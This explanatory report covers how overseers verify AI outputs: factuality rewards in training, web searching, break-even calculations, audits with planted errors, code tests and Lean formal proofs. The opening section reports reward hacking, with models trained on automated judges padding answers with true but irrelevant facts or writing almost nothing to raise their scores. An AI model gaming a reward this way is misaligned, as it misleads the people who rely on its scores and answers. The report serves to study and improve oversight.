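Developers can also use a judge's scores as rewards in training. As with human raters, the model can then learn from the judge's mistakes.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta with VeriScore in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Training requires many checks, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so they first built a version that took less than five seconds. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different rewards and used another model, GPT-4o, to compare its answers with those it gave before this training.

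| What the reward included | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims with support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims with support, plus answer quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row has the best factuality scores, but its answers were the least popular. It had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked a model in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

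SAFE's relevance check might have caught some of this. VeriScore's creators left out that step, arguing that SAFE's version removed too many claims worth checking. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding a reward for answers that an AI judge preferred to the untrained model's. They used different models to run VeriScore in training and in the final test, but both versions relied on Google searches. Both could have accepted a false claim that web pages supported, and no people checked the answers.

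A stricter reward can avoid some of these problems. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if the retrieved pages contradicted nothing in its answer and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer with true facts did not raise the reward. This training cut the average share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5% and barely changed the quality of its answers to general requests. Training the same model on VeriScore cut the share to 40.6% but made its general answers clearly worse.

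The model's biographies improved mostly because it stopped making claims it got wrong. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model also learned to say "I don't know", which it did on 55% of one set of short questions. When the researchers loosened a setting that kept it close to the original model, it instead learned to write very short answers that said little.

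A false claim passes under this reward if no page contradicts it, as it did under the rule that Jain and colleagues gave their raters. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the risk by leaving out training questions with fewer than three relevant pages. Their final test, unlike the reward, required evidence for each claim, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of this loophole. But a developer who used the reward on obscure subjects could teach a model that false claims are safe where the web has little information.

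The gains from such training may be hard to reproduce. Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods on the same small model, and none substantially improved its factual accuracy in a common test. The model trained with one method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies because it had learned to write almost nothing, averaging 0.4 supported claims per biography. The team gave Meta's method only about a tenth of its original training, so its weak result in this test doesn't refute Meta's original result.

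True but irrelevant claims also appeared in 36% of the biographies from Meta's method. The other methods that wrote long biographies had similar or higher rates, so this is better evidence that the reward failed to discourage padding than that it caused the padding.

A more accurate judge is harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI graders that checked answers against lists of criteria without searching the web. With the weaker grader, the model's scores rose sharply, but its scores from a panel of stronger judges rose much less. With the stronger grader, both sets of scores rose together. Even then, the panel disagreed on 15% to 28% of the criteria the grader had newly credited.

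It also matters whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small model using deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker recorded its true performance. Training with a checker that accepted answers too readily lowered true performance in every repeat. These tasks had exact rules, so the result may not carry over fully to web searches, but a judge that accepts a claim because some page repeats it makes the same kind of mistake.

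On ordinary answers, VeriScore rejects true claims more often than it accepts false ones. When two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims it accepted. But that figure could fall during training, because a model earns more reward for false claims that VeriScore accepts than for false claims it rejects. Common misconceptions would be especially likely to persist.

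## When does checking by search help an overseer, and how should it be done?

Searching helps when the extra right answers it leads an overseer to accept outweigh the extra wrong ones. This depends on how often the AI is right, what the web contains on the subject and how the overseer searches. Other kinds of check work better for some outputs, such as code or new mathematical proofs.

### The break-even point

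Suppose a share p of an AI's answers are right. Searching makes an overseer accept g percentage points more of the right answers and h points more of the wrong ones. Then:

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h

Searching raises accuracy when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × h. It makes no difference when the two are equal, which happens at

p = h ÷ (g + h)

If the AI is right more often than this, searching raises overall accuracy. If it is right less often, searching lowers it.

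The news experiments by Aslett and colleagues give values for g and h. In study 1, searching raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points and in false ones by 5.7, so the break-even share is 5.7 ÷ 12.9, or about 44%. The table gives the break-even share for each study and applies the same effects to 1,000 hypothetical answers from an AI that is right 75% of the time.

| Study | Break-even share of right answers | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted |
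|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 54 | 14 |
| 2 | 77%* | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 58% | 35 | 17 |
| 4 | 69%* | 23 | 17 |
| 5 | 42% | 113 | 27 |

*The gain on true articles was not statistically significant, so this figure is especially uncertain.

If search had the effects found in study 1, accuracy would rise by about four percentage points, but the overseer would accept 14 more falsehoods. If it had the effects found in study 2, accuracy would fall very slightly.

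These figures use results from experiments on news articles and only illustrate the method. A chatbot's mistakes may be easier or harder to look up than false news stories. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on common misconceptions, searching made people trust false answers less and correct answers more. When that happens, there is no break-even point, because searching improves accuracy however often the AI is right.

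### What a missed error costs

The calculation so far treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm, searching is worthwhile only when

p × g > c × (1 − p) × h

With study 1's effects and an AI that is right 75% of the time, searching helps only if c is below about 3.8. For someone checking film trivia, c may be well below that, but it is probably far above it for a pharmacist checking a dose, who would do more harm than good by searching the way people did in study 1.

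The limit rises as the AI gets more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers for a search to support. At 95% accuracy, the limit is 24. But higher accuracy also makes it harder for any check to beat accepting every answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, an overseer who wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers must catch 95% of its wrong ones to match the accuracy of someone who never checks.

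This comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the same overseer needs to catch only about 10% of the errors to do better than accepting everything. So the case for checking a very accurate AI depends mostly on how bad its rare mistakes are, and overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

### When a search is likely to work

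Searching is most likely to help when reliable sources address the particular claim, as they usually did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Plenty of coverage of the general subject isn't enough, as the Covid-19 articles in study 4 showed. Searching is risky for claims about breaking news, obscure names and specialised details.

It also helps if the overseer can see where a claim came from. A claim about welfare recipients should trace back to a government statistic, and a claim about a drug trial to a published paper. If the supporting pages name no source, the overseer can't tell whether they are independent of each other.

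The query should not contain the AI's answer, since a search engine tends to return pages that match the words it receives.

Finally, the overseer must be able to understand and apply what the pages say. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could presumably find accurate pages about evidence law, but most had no legal training. Skill at searching also matters. In study 5, Aslett and colleagues found that people one standard deviation higher in digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points less likely to search with the article's headline or web address, a sizeable difference given that only about 9% of queries did this.

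No experiment has varied all four conditions, so this list comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways. It still suggests that, before searching, an overseer should ask whether a reliable page would probably say so if the answer were wrong, and whether they would recognise it. If either is unlikely, finding no contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is right, and the overseer should consider another kind of check.

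### A procedure for checking

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. The notes in brackets describe the evidence for each step.

1. Research the question and write down an answer before seeing the AI's. (Partly tested)
2. Write the search query from the question, not from the AI's answer. (Partly tested)
3. Look for what should exist if the AI is wrong. (Partly tested, but not with web searches)
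4. Trace supporting pages back to their origin. (Untested for AI answers)
5. Check that the facts lead to the conclusion. (Reasoned, untested)
6. Answer "cannot determine" if the evidence doesn't settle the claim. (Reasoned, untested)

Overseers probably need to research a question, not just make a quick guess, before they see the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had participants record a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, but people still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them. The small group who never saw the AI's answer did about as well as everyone else, so researching first may not lower accuracy much. It also gives the overseer a second opinion that the AI hasn't influenced.

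Hiding the answer may not remove the AI's influence completely. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers can often guess what a model would say, and that the guess alone could sway them. In their example, someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about sharing human goals already knows that the model will say it does.

Answering first also shows what the overseer already knew. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the chatbot, a strategy that works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

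Independently researching every claim in a long answer would take too much time, so the overseer can do this for the claim that answers the question and check the others more lightly.

The evidence on how to write the query comes from Leung and Urminsky's experiments and the browser logs from study 5. A single phrase in a query can lead to many of the unreliable results. For the article about an "engineered famine", 83% of the queries that returned an unreliable site contained those two words.

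Telling people to search in their own words may not be enough, because that tip had no measurable effect in the experiment by Elsweiler and colleagues. Filling in the search box with the question may work better, since people rarely changed the queries that Nahar and colleagues supplied. No study has compared searching with the question to searching with the AI's answer while keeping everything else the same.

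To look for a refutation, the overseer writes down before searching what a reliable source would say if the AI were wrong. If the AI says that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, the overseer would look for an official page that says it is free.

The closest test is the first study by Recchia and colleagues, in which people questioned a chatbot without using the web. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. Overall, however, their stated probabilities were less accurate, probably because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, which favoured people who confidently agreed with it.

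The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the AI simply supported the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions can work, but it would fail if the model's wrong answers were consistent with each other.

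A search for a refutation can be one-sided too, like a search for the dangers of caffeine. The overseer should compare the best evidence on each side rather than reject an answer merely because some page disputes it.

To trace a claim's origin, the overseer looks up the source each supporting page names, then that source's own source, until they reach someone who could know whether the claim is true. Pages that share an unusual phrase, an odd figure or the same mistake probably share an origin, so the overseer should count them as one source. Some evidence supports lessons such as SIFT, which teach people to investigate who runs a site, but nobody has tested whether overseers can learn to spot claims that began with the AI they are checking.

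After confirming the facts, the overseer checks the inference by asking whether the facts could all be true and the conclusion still false. In the earlier contract-law example, that question might lead the overseer to search for when a withdrawal takes effect, which is the rule the AI left out.

Splitting an answer into facts and looking each one up may not help with such questions. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated version based on SAFE, which did no better than asking a model the question directly. A person who can't follow the reasoning should pass the answer to an expert.

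Letting people answer "could not determine" doesn't by itself keep a search from misleading them. Aslett and colleagues offered that option in all five studies. In study 2, among people who were undecided about a false article before searching, more switched to "true" than to "false or misleading" afterward.

Overseers therefore need a rule for when to leave a claim undecided. They could accept a claim only after finding a source that addresses it directly and didn't get it from the AI. Professional fact-checkers leave claims undecided too. Among those hired by Aslett and colleagues, the most common verdict was "could not determine" for 16 of 155 articles.

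An organisation discourages raters from answering "undecided" if it pays only for definite verdicts or tells them to avoid skipping items. It also has to decide what to do with undecided items. Sending them to an expert is reasonable if there are few, but a strict rule could produce too many.

### How to audit overseers

An organisation can find out whether its checks work by mixing seeded errors, which are answers it knows are wrong, into the overseers' normal work. It also needs to include answers it knows are right, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

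*To Believe or Not To Believe* shows how to do this. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract details from three news articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. They then asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the correct ones in format and level of detail. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

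The 162 participants, all in the United States, each judged 15 answers. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

The groups differed much more in how many errors they caught. The table's figures are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates, and the last column shows estimated accuracy if only 10% of the answers were wrong.

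| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy with 30% wrong | Accuracy with 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 81% | 92% |

People who saw the explanations missed about 60% of the errors. Yet if errors were rarer and people behaved the same way, this group would have the highest overall accuracy. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy could choose the method that catches the fewest mistakes. An audit should therefore report accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, along with confidence before and after the search.

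How well searching works also depends on the type of error. A mistake the auditor has just invented will usually have no supporting pages on the web, so a search should expose it fairly easily. Common misconceptions and wrong conclusions from true facts are harder to catch, so an audit that contains only invented errors will make searching seem more effective than it is. The most realistic test uses mistakes the AI has made on questions with known answers, as Recchia and colleagues' test did.

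An audit also needs enough planted errors to estimate the overseer's catch rate precisely. If an overseer catches 80% of 12 planted errors, the estimate is uncertain by roughly 23 percentage points either way. At the same catch rate, the margin is about 11 points with 50 errors and between 5 and 6 with 200.

To measure the effect of searching itself, the organisation can randomly choose which answers overseers check with a search and which they judge without one. Comparing the two groups gives the organisation its own values of g and h for the break-even calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances as small as the one in study 1, from 30% to 35.7%, it would need roughly 1,100 judgements of wrong answers in each group. A large rating operation could collect that many, but a small team could reliably detect only larger effects.

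Planting many errors may also make overseers more suspicious than usual, so a low rate is more realistic but takes longer to give results. The organisation should remove the planted answers before it uses the overseers' labels for training.

### Judging against a supplied document

An overseer can avoid the open web by checking an answer against a document the organisation already trusts. This works for questions such as whether a summary matches a report or whether a contract contains a certain clause.

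In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 called WebGPT to browse the web and collect quotations to support its answers. People could then judge the answers against those quotations without doing their own research. But the model chose the quotations, so it could learn to pick ones that raters would find convincing. The check is safer if someone other than the model chooses the document.

In the study by Irons and colleagues, people given three passages took an average of 33 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 46 seconds for those given the full article. The software found the passages by searching the article for words from the AI's answer. On the open web, this method could find pages that repeat the AI's mistake. The risk was lower here because every passage came from the same article and none could have been copied from the AI.

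But passages can leave out something important. People who had only passages rejected more correct answers, perhaps because they couldn't find full support for them. On answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the passages group wasn't statistically significant. On simple details such as a location, the three groups did about equally well.

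The AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' study might have helped people catch more errors if the model had been told to look for them. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained that the answer was wrong anyway. Still, Jain and colleagues also found that raters did better with evidence alone than with an AI's verdict.

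Checking an answer against a document shows only that the two match. If the document is wrong or out of date, the overseer will accept the same mistake.

### Running the code

When an AI writes a program or does a calculation, the overseer can often run the program or redo the calculation. The result doesn't depend on published sources, which can be unreliable or repeat copied claims.

The difficulty is choosing a test that would expose a mistake. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. An overseer who tried only 2023, 2024 and 2028 would accept it, because it gives the right answer for all three. It fails for 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year. As with a search, the overseer learns more from a test that the code would fail if it were wrong.

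AI judges can find this hard too. Recchia and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could write a correct program themselves.

### When there is nothing independent to find

A search can't provide an independent answer when an AI output is new. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. Someone who looked up one of the solutions that day would have found the manuscript itself, outdated pages that called the problem open, and perhaps news reports that traced back to OpenAI.

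Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error undermined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. No search would have revealed it, because nobody else had written about that step.

Citations can make a new result look better supported than it is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an AI model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other results that were new in the same release. An overseer who looked up those results would find both in manuscripts by the same model.

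A search can confirm the earlier work that a new proof draws on. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to two very different problems. An overseer could look up those papers and check what they prove. That wouldn't show that the model had combined them correctly, just as confirming the rules of contract law didn't show that the AI's conclusion followed from them.

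Experts can check the reasoning itself, but their time is scarce. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist may need far longer to read one, and one of the papers is 199 pages long. Some are also badly written. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

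Experts outside mathematics are limited too. Aslett and colleagues paid professional fact-checkers $10 per article and usually needed five for each article. The fact-checkers still often disagreed.

### What a formal proof can settle

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. Many mathematicians use a language called Lean. The check works equally well for new and old theorems, and nobody has to follow the whole argument.

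For example, the 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. An overseer who knows Lean can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

The overseer still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Lean's usual definition of the natural numbers includes zero, so the example is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it.

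About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. An overseer who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have made much the same mistake as someone who trusts a citation without opening it.

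Some statements are too long to check easily. Xena describes the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most complicated definitions.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the same author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. These are reasons to test a formal proof properly, but the author had no reason to think OpenAI's would fail.

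One way to avoid a mismatched statement is to write the statement before the AI starts work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems in which AI systems must prove or disprove statements already written in Lean. Since each statement is fixed, a system can't succeed by proving something easier.

Formal checking is also becoming available to more people. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor explains how mathematicians can use AI to check their own papers, with instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. But most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether ambulances are free in Japan, can't be written as a theorem for Lean to check.

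Even in mathematics, a formal proof may cover only part of what a paper says. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that, according to a public build report, the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, so an overseer who wanted to rely on that result would need to check it separately.
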